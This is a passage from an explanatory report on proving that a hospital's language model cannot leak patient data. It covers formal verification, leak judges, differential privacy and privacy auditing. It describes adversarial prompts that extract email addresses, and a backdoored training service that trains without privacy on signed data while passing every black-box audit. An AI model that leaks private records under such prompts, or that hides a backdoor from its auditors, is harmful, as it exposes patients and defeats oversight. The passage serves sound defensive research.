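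The new algorithms can also count solutions, which is necessary for computing exact leak probabilities. However, *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026) describes them as unlikely to be practical. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm runs an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes any formula that fits in a computer's memory.

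The hospital could also make the proof easier by adding a filter. In the version Feng and Stiller describe, the filter runs the judge on every reply and substitutes a fixed harmless reply whenever the judge finds a leak. No prompt can then produce a reply that the judge counts as a leak, whatever the model computes. This proof takes one line and works for a model of any size, but it assumes that nobody can bypass the filter, and the guarantee doesn't cover leaks that the judge misses.

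### What counts as a leak?

In the planted-secret experiments, the judge knew the 16-character code it was looking for, but it would have missed the code if it had been written backwards or encoded twice. A programmer could add rules for these disguises, but there would always be others. The theory also allows for a judge that recognises translations and paraphrases, provided someone can write an efficient program to do it.

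A judge that doesn't know the secret raises many false alarms. Feng and Stiller searched 26,854 stored replies with a detector that looked only for 16 consecutive characters of the right kind. It caught all 6,426 leaks but also flagged 4,974 replies that contained the wrong code, so 44% of its alarms were false. A judge for the hospital would need the patients' real details to avoid such mistakes, and the hospital would then have another copy of those details to protect.

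Disclosure of a diagnosis is harder to define, because a letter can reveal one without naming it. If the judge flagged every drug used to treat HIV, it would also flag letters to people who take some of the same drugs to prevent infection. A less strict rule would miss disclosures that a doctor would recognise immediately.

A leak can also be spread over several replies. The formal problem covers one prompt and one reply, but an attacker could ask ten yes-or-no questions about a patient, and the answers together could distinguish 1,024 possibilities. To cover such leaks, the domain would have to include whole conversations, and the judge would have to assess all the replies together.

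Under contextual integrity, whether a disclosure counts as a leak also depends on the recipient and the purpose. Someone would therefore have to turn the hospital's disclosure rules into a program that gives a definite answer in every case, including cases on which the hospital's staff would disagree.

The hospital could define some leaks exactly, such as a patient number appearing in a reply in any of a listed set of formats. A proof that no prompt causes such a leak would give a clear but narrow guarantee. Nobody has an equally exact definition of revealing Mrs Smith's diagnosis to someone who should not know it, so a proof could cover only the hospital's approximation. A letter could pass a check based on that approximation and still reveal to her employer that she is ill.

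## How far have proofs about real networks got?

The hardness theorems don't rule out proofs about particular networks, and researchers have been producing such proofs since at least 2017. A program called a verifier calculates limits on what the network can output for a whole set of inputs, instead of running the network on each one. The resulting proof can cover infinitely many inputs, which no test can do.

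### Bounding a whole range of inputs

Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero:

f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x)

Up to x = 0.5, the first unit gives 0, so f(x) = −x. Above that, f(x) = x − 1. The output therefore lies between −0.5 and 0.

Suppose a verifier has to prove that the output never exceeds 0.1. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Since 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's output has the same range. Subtracting one range from the other gives −1 to 1, which is correct but too loose to rule out outputs above 0.1. The upper bound of 1 comes from combining an output of 1 from the first unit with an output of 0 from the second, although no single x produces both.

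This range is four times as wide as the true one, and the calculation for the next layer has to start from it. If each of ten layers widened the range by a factor of four, the final range would be about a million times too wide.

A better method keeps track of how each unit depends on x. Here the first unit never gives more than x or less than (2x − 1)/2, and the second gives exactly x, so

(2x − 1)/2 − x = −0.5 ≤ f(x) ≤ x − x = 0

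These straight-line limits happen to be exact for two units, but in a network with thousands of units they leave gaps that accumulate from layer to layer.

Branching narrows the gaps by dividing the problem into cases. With simple intervals, the lower half of the input range gives the exact answer, and pieces of width w in the upper half give bounds of −0.5 − w and w. Five pieces of width 0.1 are enough for the upper half, which makes six pieces in total. But if a network had 30 inputs and each needed six pieces, there would be about 10²³ combinations. Verifiers often branch on the units instead, treating positive and negative inputs to a ReLU as separate cases. Thirty undecided units still give about a billion combinations. Branch-and-bound methods avoid many of them by calculating bounds for each case, dropping the cases that are already proved, and splitting only the rest.

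### What the leading verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the field's annual contest. Eleven teams entered, up from eight in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 contest had 3,618 problems about 553 networks. Each problem specifies a network, a set of allowed inputs, a condition on the output and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branching and runs on graphics processors.

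The time limits averaged about two and a half minutes per problem. Four of the 30 benchmarks show the range of sizes:

| Network's task | Parameters | Numbers in the input | Problems | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 20 seconds |
| Aircraft collision detection | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 2 minutes |
| Vision, with a small transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 1.7 minutes |
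| Image classification | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 20 minutes |

These are the sizes of the problems given to the tools, and a tool may run out of time before solving one. A nine-billion-parameter language model has about 65 times as many parameters as the largest of these networks. The sentence classifier is closest in subject to the hospital's problem, but the language model is more than two million times its size.

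A typical problem is to determine whether a classifier gives the same answer for every small change to one image. Work on text transformers has had similarly narrow aims. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes the properties in earlier studies as toy specifications, such as robustness to small changes in the input or to word substitutions from a list. A proof of this kind covers only one sentence and its close variants, and it concerns a single label rather than a whole letter. The hospital needs a proof that covers every prompt anyone might type.

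The contest's new problem format can express one property that matters for secrets, non-interference. A problem can now refer to the same network more than once, so it can compare two runs that differ only in the secret. For example, the hospital could state this property exactly for a small network that sorts referrals and give it to a verifier.

Even a correct proof may not hold for the software that runs the network. Many verifiers prove results for exact arithmetic, but real software rounds numbers. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the conditions, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. The organisers now check every counterexample in one fixed software environment, but Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases could still give different results elsewhere. Feng and Stiller found that even batching can change a model's reply,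 so the hospital would need a proof that allows for rounding in its own software.

### Turning an explanation into a shorter proof

An ordinary verifier works without information about what the network's parts are for. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an explanation of how a network works to shorten the proof.

They trained 151 small transformers to name the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer with a single attention head and no multi-layer perceptron. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and the models were right on 99.92% of them on average. The aim was to prove a lower bound b on that accuracy:

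average over all inputs of [ 1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0 ] ≥ b

Running the model on every input proves the exact figure, but the cost grows enormously with longer lists or a larger vocabulary.

The attention head gives larger numbers much more weight, almost regardless of their order, and then copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4. If the input is 3, 5, 9, 12, the 12 gets about 98% of the attention, so the model outputs 12.

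One proof uses this structure to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. It assumes the numbers appear in the least favourable order. Other proofs do not check every one of those combinations.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Proved accuracy, average over the models |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
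| A shorter proof using more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. Shorter proofs give much lower bounds because the explanation is incomplete. One replaced the matrix that determines attention with its main pattern, which was about 620 times as strong as the next. Allowing for the worst case in everything left out gave a bound of 67.5%. A cruder estimate of the remainder lowered it to 28.4%.

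Gross and colleagues call these leftovers structureless errors. They look like noise, and nobody knows how they combine across the parts of a network, so a proof has to assume the worst combination. The bounds get looser with each part, much as intervals do with each layer. In a model with dozens of layers, the bounds could easily become worthless.

An average is also a weak guarantee against leaks. The method works for any score someone can define, including a count of disclosures, but a bound of 95.3% still allows almost 800,000 failures among the 16.8 million inputs.

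The original study also covered 604 other models that did the same task on lists of different lengths. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compared four interpretability methods and judged compact proofs promising. They cite a case where two published explanations of the same model contradict each other. A proof could help to choose between them, since a more faithful explanation tends to give a tighter bound. But their judgement is about the quality of explanations and does not show that the proofs can scale to larger models. Nobody has a complete explanation of the hospital's model to start a proof from.

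### Proofs about the replies to one prompt

Proofs can also cover a network's replies without examining its internals. The possible replies to one prompt form a tree, in which every branch is a next token with a known probability. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) introduces LLMChecker, a tool that builds part of this tree and gives it to a model checker, a program that explores every state of a system and calculates, for example, the probability of reaching an unwanted one.

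The user chooses a starting text, a depth, and how many tokens to keep at each step. In one run, the tool started from the opening words of the novel *Lolita* and kept at most five tokens at each of five steps. It found that the probability of producing a close match to the original was 33% for Gemma-7B and 6% for the smaller Gemma-2B. Each tree had fewer than 2,000 states. When the tool kept up to 15 tokens per step for Mistral-7B, still generating only five tokens of text, the tree grew to about 260,000 states and took more than 13 hours to build and check.

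The result is exact for the branches that the tool keeps. In the *Lolita* runs, it kept the most likely tokens at each step until they made up 90% of the probability, or until it had five tokens. Even if it reached 90% every time, up to 41% of the probability could be unexamined after five steps (1 − 0.9⁵). A result of zero would therefore not show that the model cannot produce a text.

*BEAVER* counts everything unexplored as undecided. It always extends the most probable unfinished reply and keeps separate running totals of the probability of replies that pass and fail the judge. If finished replies with a total probability of 0.6 pass and 0.3 fail, the remaining 0.1 is unexplored, so the leak probability lies between 0.3 and 0.4. The bounds are valid whenever the search stops, and the paper proves that no other order of exploration reaches a chosen tolerance with fewer runs of the model.

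This works on real language models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. In the privacy test, models were prompted for email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails, under many different adversarial instructions, and replies were limited to 16 tokens. For each of five models, at least 42% of these prompts had a leak probability above 10%, with 95% confidence. Each prompt also listed five other people's addresses at the same domain, so a model may often have inferred an address from the pattern instead of memorizing it.

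Longer replies were harder to certify. In a test for insecure program code, with replies of up to 32 tokens, the tool certified 103 of 300 prompts to Qwen3-4B as risky and 54 as safe, and left 143 undecided. "Safe" means that acceptable replies have at least 90% of the probability, so a safe prompt could still give a bad reply up to one time in ten. Each prompt took about two minutes. A discharge summary can run to hundreds of tokens, and the number of replies to explore grows quickly with length. The bounds also assume plain random sampling from the model's own probabilities, so they would not apply if the hospital used another decoding rule.

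### Certificates over a distribution of prompts

A tester can combine such bounds with random sampling to draw conclusions about many prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues designed Lumos, a programming language for describing distributions of prompts. A Lumos program links pieces of text in a graph, picks pieces at random and assembles them into a prompt. The software runs the model on many independent prompts and calculates a confidence interval, usually at the 95% level, for how often the model behaves as required. The hospital could write a Lumos program that combines patients' names, staff roles and types of request.

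One privacy test used ten programs to generate prompts. Each program combined one request for an Enron email address with random instructions such as "Do not redact the email address." The test drew 50 prompts from each program and used *BEAVER* to bound the probability of a leak for each prompt. Qwen3-4B reportedly had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information.

That figure averages very different results. For three of the ten programs, the certified leak probability was at least 79%. For the other seven, the lower limit was zero and the upper limit was between 21% and 46%. Much of this uncertainty comes from the small sample, because with 50 prompts the statistical margin is about 21 percentage points even if every prompt gives the same result.

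When the researchers instead drew one reply per prompt with the default decoding settings, the interval for safe replies was 94% to 99%. They attribute the difference to the decoding rule. An operator could choose between an alarming certificate and a reassuring one for the same weights, both valid, so a regulator would have to check which rule the operator actually uses.

Like the bound from an ordinary clean sample, a Lumos certificate covers only an average, in this case over the prompts that its program can generate. It does not cover an attacker who keeps sending the worst of those prompts.

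### Simpler stand-ins for the model

Some researchers try to replace the transformer with something existing tools can analyse. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) approximates a one-layer transformer with a weighted automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a weight for every move between them. To score a text, the automaton multiplies the weights along each path that reads the text, then adds up the products. Well-established algorithms can compare two such machines or check their properties.

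To find the automaton, the method fills in a table. Each row is a beginning of a text, each column is an ending, and each entry is the model's output for the two joined. If every row is a combination of a few basic patterns, a small automaton can reproduce the table. If the combinations only approximate the rows, the automaton's error is at most a known factor times the error of that approximation.

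The table soon becomes too large to build. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and beginnings and endings of at most two tokens, it has about 10²⁰ entries. Agarwal and colleagues have not yet tried the method on real transformers, and they regard the exponential growth as a basic obstacle rather than a flaw in their design. Approximation would also weaken any guarantee, because even if the automaton never leaked, the transformer could still leak with a probability up to the remaining error.

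*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) uses a small programming language, C-RASP, which describes much of what transformers can learn to do with sequences. Its programs work mainly by counting. To recognise balanced brackets, for example, a program counts the opening and closing brackets so far, rejects the text if the closing ones are ever ahead, and requires equal totals at the end. The researchers translate these programs into a language that fast model checkers already support. The checker can then prove that two programs agree on every text of every length, which tests on sample texts cannot do.

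In one application, the software searched for a smaller program equivalent to a known one. It succeeded on 15 of 18 tasks within a 300-second limit, and verification took between 10 and 91 seconds. But the search builds its programs from labelled examples rather than extracting them from a trained transformer, so the proofs apply only to the programs. They would cover the hospital's model only if someone also proved that the model behaves like the program. The programs are also written in a language for counting symbols, which is far from able to express a task like writing discharge letters.

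### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers want developers to prove that powerful AI systems are safe before using them. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that provably safe systems are "the only path to controllable AGI" (AI that matches people across most kinds of work). In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues wrote that such a guarantee requires a mathematical model of the world that the system acts in, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that provides a checkable proof.

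One argument for proofs is that testing has limits. Another is that a proof is easier to check than to find, so a capable AI could do the difficult search and a small, trusted program could check the result. Nobody would then have to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

Chaudhary and colleagues call proofs about a language model's internals "fundamentally incompatible" with modern systems. They argue that such proofs do not scale, that their bounds become too loose, and that outsiders rarely get access to the weights. They also think some failures are inevitable among so many possible inputs, so the sensible thing to certify is the failure rate. Another objection is that many of the properties people want are hard to specify, because they come from ethics and have no natural formal definition.

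A developer could try to make the network easier to verify, for instance by limiting how fast its output can change as the input changes. Agarwal and colleagues doubt this is worthwhile, because such limits weaken the sharp attention that transformers rely on and produce certificates too weak to justify the loss of ability.

Supporters can reply that a proof could cover something simpler than a huge network. An AI could write an ordinary program to do the task and a proof about that program, or a small verified component could control what the network is allowed to do. This is a good answer for exact properties, such as keeping patient numbers out of replies. But a proof that an employer couldn't infer a diagnosis from a letter would need a mathematical model of the world that includes what the employer already knows and how people draw conclusions from prose.

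On present evidence, the critics are right about the hospital's language model, because no verifier comes close to covering every prompt to a model of that size. But supporters of proof want the patient protected against prompts that nobody thought to include, and a certified failure rate does not provide that protection.

AI is changing how much human effort this work takes. AI systems now write many machine-checked proofs and can also build verifiers. Two researchers used Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code for two months to build Vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 competition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote correct Lumos programs for all the properties in that study, after people had refined the English descriptions up to three times.

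With this help, the hospital might soon be able to afford proofs that once required a team of specialists. It would still have to decide what the specification should say, and even a better AI mathematician could not produce a proof if the shortest one about the hospital's model is too long for any computer to write down.

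## What does differential privacy guarantee, and can it be checked?

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the outcome of training, which is the claim of limited influence. The proof depends only on the steps of the training procedure, so the hospital could prove this about its nine-billion-parameter model without understanding the model's weights.

### The definition

Let A be a training procedure that uses random numbers, so that repeated runs on the same data give different weights. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ by one record, such as the hospital's letters with and without one letter about Mrs Smith. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

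Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

For example, S could be all the models that name Mrs Smith's diagnosis when someone types in her appointment details. With ε = 1, training is at most 2.7 times as likely to produce such a model with the letter as without it, apart from δ. If ε and δ were both zero, no letter could affect the model, so it would learn nothing from the letters.

The term δ allows for rare failures. A procedure that published each letter in full with probability δ, and otherwise ignored it, would satisfy the definition. The hospital should therefore choose a δ far smaller than one divided by the number of letters.

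ε also limits how certain an attacker can become about whether the letter was in the training data. If the attacker starts at 50%, then, ignoring δ, examining the model can raise their certainty to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 73% for ε = 1, 88% for ε = 2 and 98% for ε = 4.

The guarantee also covers anything someone later computes from the weights, as *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* notes for the model's replies. It holds for every prompt and decoding rule, and against an insider who probes the activations. Rounding the weights or fine-tuning the model on unrelated data cannot weaken it, whereas both can bring back data that unlearning was supposed to remove. But it protects only training data, not the records the model receives in its context on the wards.

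### Private training, step by step

The usual method is DP-SGD, or differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, set out its steps. For each record x in a random batch B, software computes the gradient g(x), the record's pull on each weight. It then shortens every gradient that is longer than a fixed limit C:

clipped g(x) = g(x) × min(1, C / ‖g(x)‖)

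If C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is. Each record can now change the sum of the batch's gradients by at most C. The software then adds random noise z, drawn for each weight from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC, and updates the weights with learning rate η:

new weights = old weights − η × (sum of clipped gradients + z) / |B|

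Suppose C and σ are both 1, and a batch contains 1,000 letters with the hospital's standard opening sentence. If each letter pushes one weight by 0.5, the pushes add up to 500 while the noise is around 1, so the model learns the sentence. If a phone number appears in a single letter and pushes a weight by 0.5, that push is smaller than the noise.

Every step reveals a little about the records, so a program called a privacy accountant computes the total ε. The simplest rule is to add up the ε of every step, which gives 10 for 1,000 steps at 0.01 each. Better accountants compute much smaller provable totals. They track how the privacy loss is distributed instead of adding up worst cases, and they take into account that a record affects a step only if it is in that step's batch.

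Clipping limits a letter's effect on the network whatever the network computes, so nobody has to work out what that effect would be. But computing a separate gradient for every record takes more memory and time than ordinary training. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* also objects that DP-SGD protects against an attacker who has the weights, although users of most deployed models see only the replies. The objection is reasonable for a company that keeps its weights secret, but the hospital has staff who could copy its model.

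### How hard a secret is to extract

Che and colleagues turn ε into a limit on extraction. Let κ be the attacker's chance of guessing a secret without help from the record that contains it. Ignoring δ, the attacker's chance of extracting the secret from the model is at most

the smaller of e^ε × κ and 1 − e^−ε × (1 − κ)

The attacker may send any number of prompts and adapt each one to earlier replies. Only the number of final guesses counts, because more guesses raise κ. For a single guess, the limits are:

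| ε | Random four-digit code | Yes-or-no diagnosis, both equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 81.6% |
| 2 | 0.07% | 93.2% |
| 4 | 0.55% | 99.1% |
| 8 | 29.8% | 99.98% |

At ε = 4, e^ε is about 54.6, so the chance of extracting the code can rise from 0.01% to at most 0.55%. With ten guesses, the limit is 5.5%. The guarantee is nearly useless for the diagnosis, because an attacker is right half the time without the model and the guarantee rules out only success rates above 99.1%.

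Che and colleagues also construct procedures that reach the limit, so no tighter limit can hold for every procedure with the same ε. Ordinary private training may reveal much less about a diagnosis, but ε alone is not enough to prove it.

The limit on extraction also depends on what the attacker already knows. A random date of birth from the past 80 years has more than 29,000 possible values, so at ε = 4 the chance of extracting it in one guess is below 0.2%. If the attacker knows the year, only 365 values remain and the limit rises to 15%.

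The guarantee weakens quickly when a secret appears in several records, because the definition compares data sets that differ by only one record. If k records contain the same secret, we apply the formula k times, using each result as the next κ. At ε = 4, the limit for a four-digit code is 0.55% with one copy, about 30% with two and 98.7% with three. Clinicians copy paragraphs between letters, so the hospital could easily have three copies of a detail.

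### Whose data the guarantee covers

An ε means little unless the unit of protection, or what counts as one record, is also stated. A record could be a passage of text, a letter, or everything about one patient. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating private synthetic data, warns that protecting single examples may not stop a model from memorizing a detail that recurs in one person's examples, such as a bank account number. *Differentially Private Learning of Markov Chains* (2026) makes a similar point about conversations, where protecting one item can still leave a pattern across the whole conversation exposed.

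The clinical experiment by Ronaghi and colleagues had about 14 notes per patient. Suppose the hospital trained on similar data with ε = 2 per note. Simply adding these values would give ε = 28 for a patient with 14 notes, and e^28 is more than a trillion. The hospital could instead combine all of a patient's notes into one gradient before clipping, so that the guarantee applies to the patient. It would then need more noise, or more patients, for the same ε.

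The hospital must still decide whom each letter belongs to. *How to DP-fy Your Data* describes a scheme that assigns each email only to its sender, although the email may also contain information about the recipient. If the hospital assigned each letter only to its patient, Mrs Smith's protection would not cover a letter about her daughter that mentions Mrs Smith's illness. Treating each family as one unit would cover the letter, but according to the guide, very large units make private training much harder.

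Private fine-tuning doesn't cover the public model's pretraining data, and it doesn't erase anything the model memorized from that data. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) warns that calling such a model private can create "a false sense of security".

The guarantee also allows conclusions that would have been possible without the patient's data. Suppose a model learns from thousands of letters that doctors prescribe a certain combination of drugs only for HIV. Someone who knows that Mrs Smith takes those drugs can then infer her diagnosis with the model's help. The model would have learned the same connection without her letters, so this does not qualify as a disclosure about her under differential privacy, though she may well consider it one.

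### Private language models so far

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, an open model with one billion parameters that it trained with differential privacy from the start. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google used the same mixture of 13 trillion tokens as for an earlier model, Gemma 2. Training took 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences in each batch.

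The guarantee applies to each training sequence separately, which limits what it protects. Long documents were split across several sequences, and the training mixture could include a document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. In Google's announcement, also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model's answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that never trained on that sequence. If many sequences contain the fact, the model can generally provide it. They add that protecting each user would be better where the data clearly belongs to particular users, as in a hospital.

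Privacy made the model considerably less capable:

| Test (% correct) | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion, not private | GPT-2, 1.5 billion, not private |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science, easier questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna describe this as the quality of ordinary models from about five years earlier. The developers also ran the standard extraction test on about a million training samples. They found no memorization in VaultGemma, even counting close copies, but found some in every non-private Gemma model they compared.

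VaultGemma still appears to be the largest open language model trained privately from the start. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026), a talk from June 2026, used it as the main example of private training at production scale. The talk also recommended private fine-tuning for companies with their own data, which is the realistic option for the hospital too.

Private fine-tuning can make a language model produce more false statements. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a six-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, then prompted it to write articles on topics from that data. For recent AI topics, the source article supported 37.7% of the model's claims after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The figure for the original model, which had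 not been trained on the articles, was 32.9%, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 had added little or no factual knowledge about these topics. The privately trained models generated false facts in place of those they had failed to learn. They learned a fact only if it recurred several times in the training data.

This may be less of a problem for the hospital, which wants its model to learn a style common to thousands of letters and to take each patient's facts from the record in its context. But Ramesh and colleagues did not test such letters, so the hospital would have to check its drafts for invented details.

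Google has also used private training for language models in its widely used Android keyboard, with each device as the unit. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports the privacy loss in zCDP, another scale on which a smaller number means stronger privacy. A new English model reached 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the previous one, and people typed about as fast with either. By a standard conversion, 0.215 corresponds to an ε of at most about 4.7 if δ is 10⁻¹⁰.

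These keyboard models have at most ten million parameters, and the system collected text from 11.8 million devices to train an English model. Private training is easier with many contributors because the noise needed to hide one person stays constant as more people join a batch. The hospital has far fewer patients, and its model is hundreds of times larger than the keyboard models.

### Measuring ε from the outside

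A proof gives an upper limit on ε, but the software may not do what the proof assumes. Privacy auditing looks for a lower limit instead. The auditor adds canaries to some training runs or leaves them out, and then uses membership inference to guess which ones the model was trained on. If training is (ε, δ)-differentially private, any such test must satisfy

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

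so, apart from sampling error,

ε ≥ ln[ (true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate ]

An audit can refute a privacy claim but not prove it. Suppose the proved upper limit on ε is 2. If the audit establishes that ε is at least 3, something is wrong with the proof or the software. If it establishes only that ε is at least 0.5, the true value could be 0.5, 2, or much more if the proof does not apply.

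The result depends heavily on the canaries. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) made canaries by adding a secret to ordinary text. The secret was usually one token long, and the model was unlikely to produce it by itself. One version used new tokens that appeared nowhere else in the training data. On a small Qwen2.5 model without private training, the test detected 49.6% of members with their canaries and 4.2% with the random canaries of earlier work, both at a false positive rate of 1%. By the formula, those rates correspond to ε of about 3.9 and 1.4, so the random canaries alone would have made the training look much more private than it was.

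Panda and colleagues audited a model trained with a claimed ε of 4 and obtained a lower limit on ε of about 1. They had only the model's loss on each canary, from one training run, and describe this as the first informative audit of a language model under such conditions. The result is consistent with the claim, but the true ε could also be well below 4, or above 4 if the software has an error that the canaries didn't expose.

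### What one training run can reveal

In the classic form of auditing, auditors train hundreds or thousands of models with and without the same canary, which is impractical for a large model. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) showed how to use many canaries in a single run. The auditor randomly includes or excludes each canary, trains the model once, and guesses which canaries were included. Ignoring δ, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). If 90 of 100 guesses are right, the estimate of ε is ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2, and the 95% lower limit is about 1.6.

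This saves a great deal of computation, but the limits are loose. *UniAud* (2025) reports that earlier one-run audits without access to the weights reached only about 1.3 for a claimed ε of 4, using 1,000 canaries. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, prove that even an ideal auditor can't always do better. They give three reasons, each with an example of a procedure that has no privacy at all:

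- A procedure may expose only a few records. If it publishes one record chosen at random, the auditor still has to guess about all the others.
- A disastrous result may be rare. If a procedure publishes all its data once in a thousand runs, a single run will probably look safe.
- The effects of different canaries may interfere. If a procedure publishes only whether the number of included canaries is odd or even, the auditor learns nothing about any one of them. But someone who knew about all the others could work out the last one exactly.

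Interference is a particular problem for DP-SGD because each step sums the gradients of many records. Differential privacy has to protect Mrs Smith even from someone who knows every other patient's letters, but a one-run auditor usually knows much less.

### False alarms

Audits can also overstate privacy loss. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, found that many auditors try several thresholds for their membership test and report whichever gives the highest lower limit. This selection makes the stated confidence too high. In the audits that Dorseuil and colleagues reanalysed, the uncorrected limits exceeded the theoretical maximum up to four times as often as they should have. Corrected limits were between 5% and 93% smaller.

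A simple correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of thresholds, so an auditor who tries 20 thresholds at an overall rate of 5% would test each at 0.25%. Alternatively, the auditor can choose the threshold on one part of the data and compute the limit on another. Without either method, a regulator might accuse the hospital of breaking a promise it had kept.

An easily guessed canary can also produce a false alarm. Suppose the hospital claims ε = 4, and an auditor plants a yes-or-no secret that the model then reveals in 99% of trials. Che and colleagues' formula allows up to 99.1%, so this result is compatible with the claim. To refute the claim with a success rate of 50%, the auditor would need a secret with at least 110 equally likely values. A phone number that resembles another number in the same letter could fail this condition despite its length.

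### When the software departs from the proof

Private training can go wrong in ways that are easy to overlook. Dorseuil and colleagues mention noise of the wrong size, faulty sampling of batches, and missing limits on what one record can contribute. The privacy accountant's result usually depends on each record entering each batch independently at random, so going through the data in order would invalidate it. VaultGemma's developers switched from loading data in uniform batches to random sampling to get a stronger guarantee. Ge and colleagues cite a report that one component of Apple's system for private data collection was running with differential privacy switched off.

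A trainer may also deliberately deviate from the method, since noise makes a model worse. Ge and colleagues list ways to do this, including skipping the clipping, reusing noise, and applying the method to only some training steps. The finished weights do not show whether any of this happened.

*Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) proves that efficient black-box audits cannot verify differential privacy. The proof extends the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues. A dishonest trainer could offer a service that trains privately on almost any data but checks each data set for a valid digital signature. If the service finds one, it trains without privacy protection and can reveal the training data. Auditors lack the signing key, so the service passes every efficient black-box audit even though it provides no differential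 privacy.

### Proof that private training took place

The alternative to testing the model is to check its training. A zero-knowledge proof can establish, without revealing the data, that someone carried out a computation correctly. In principle, a regulator could use one to check every clipped gradient and every random number without reading any patient's letter. But Ge and colleagues report that existing methods can make training more than 1,000 times slower, even for a model with ten million parameters.

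Bell and colleagues designed a training method that takes less computation to check than to run. It finds approximate solutions to a series of simpler problems and adds noise to each solution, and the verifier checks the solutions without repeating the search for them. For a simple classifier on a data set about the size of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the check took three hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for an earlier approach. The privacy proof requires the error to be a convex function of the weights, which means that any local minimum is also a global minimum. Neural networks don't meet this requirement, so the hospital couldn't use the method for its language model.

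Ge and colleagues rely on hardware instead. Their system adds the noise and updates the weights in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor that can sign evidence of which program it ran. Ordinary graphics processors compute and clip the gradients, and the protected program recomputes a random sample of them to catch cheating. If it checked 5% of the steps, a trainer who altered 50 steps would escape detection about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). Training took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than ordinary private training, whereas doing all of it inside the protected area took at least eight times as long.

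The check takes little computation, but it gives a weaker assurance. A trainer who alters only a few steps may go unnoticed, though Ge and colleagues argue that a trainer would have little reason to try. In their experiments on language models, altering fewer than 50 steps, or less than 1% of training, barely improved the model and caused no measurable extra leakage. These results cover only the attacks they tested, and they do not claim that every attack of this size would fail.

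Google's keyboard system makes the training program public. Each device encrypts its data so that only programs on a published list can process it, and outsiders can read those programs to check that they add the right noise. The guarantee depends on the hardware as well as the mathematics, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware has weaknesses.

If the hospital adopted such a system, a regulator could confirm that the training program clipped each record and added the stated noise. The regulator would also have to check how the hospital had divided its letters into records, because the same program with the same ε protects Mrs Smith much less if each of her letters counts as a separate record than if they all count as one.

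## Can the system around the model provide the guarantee?

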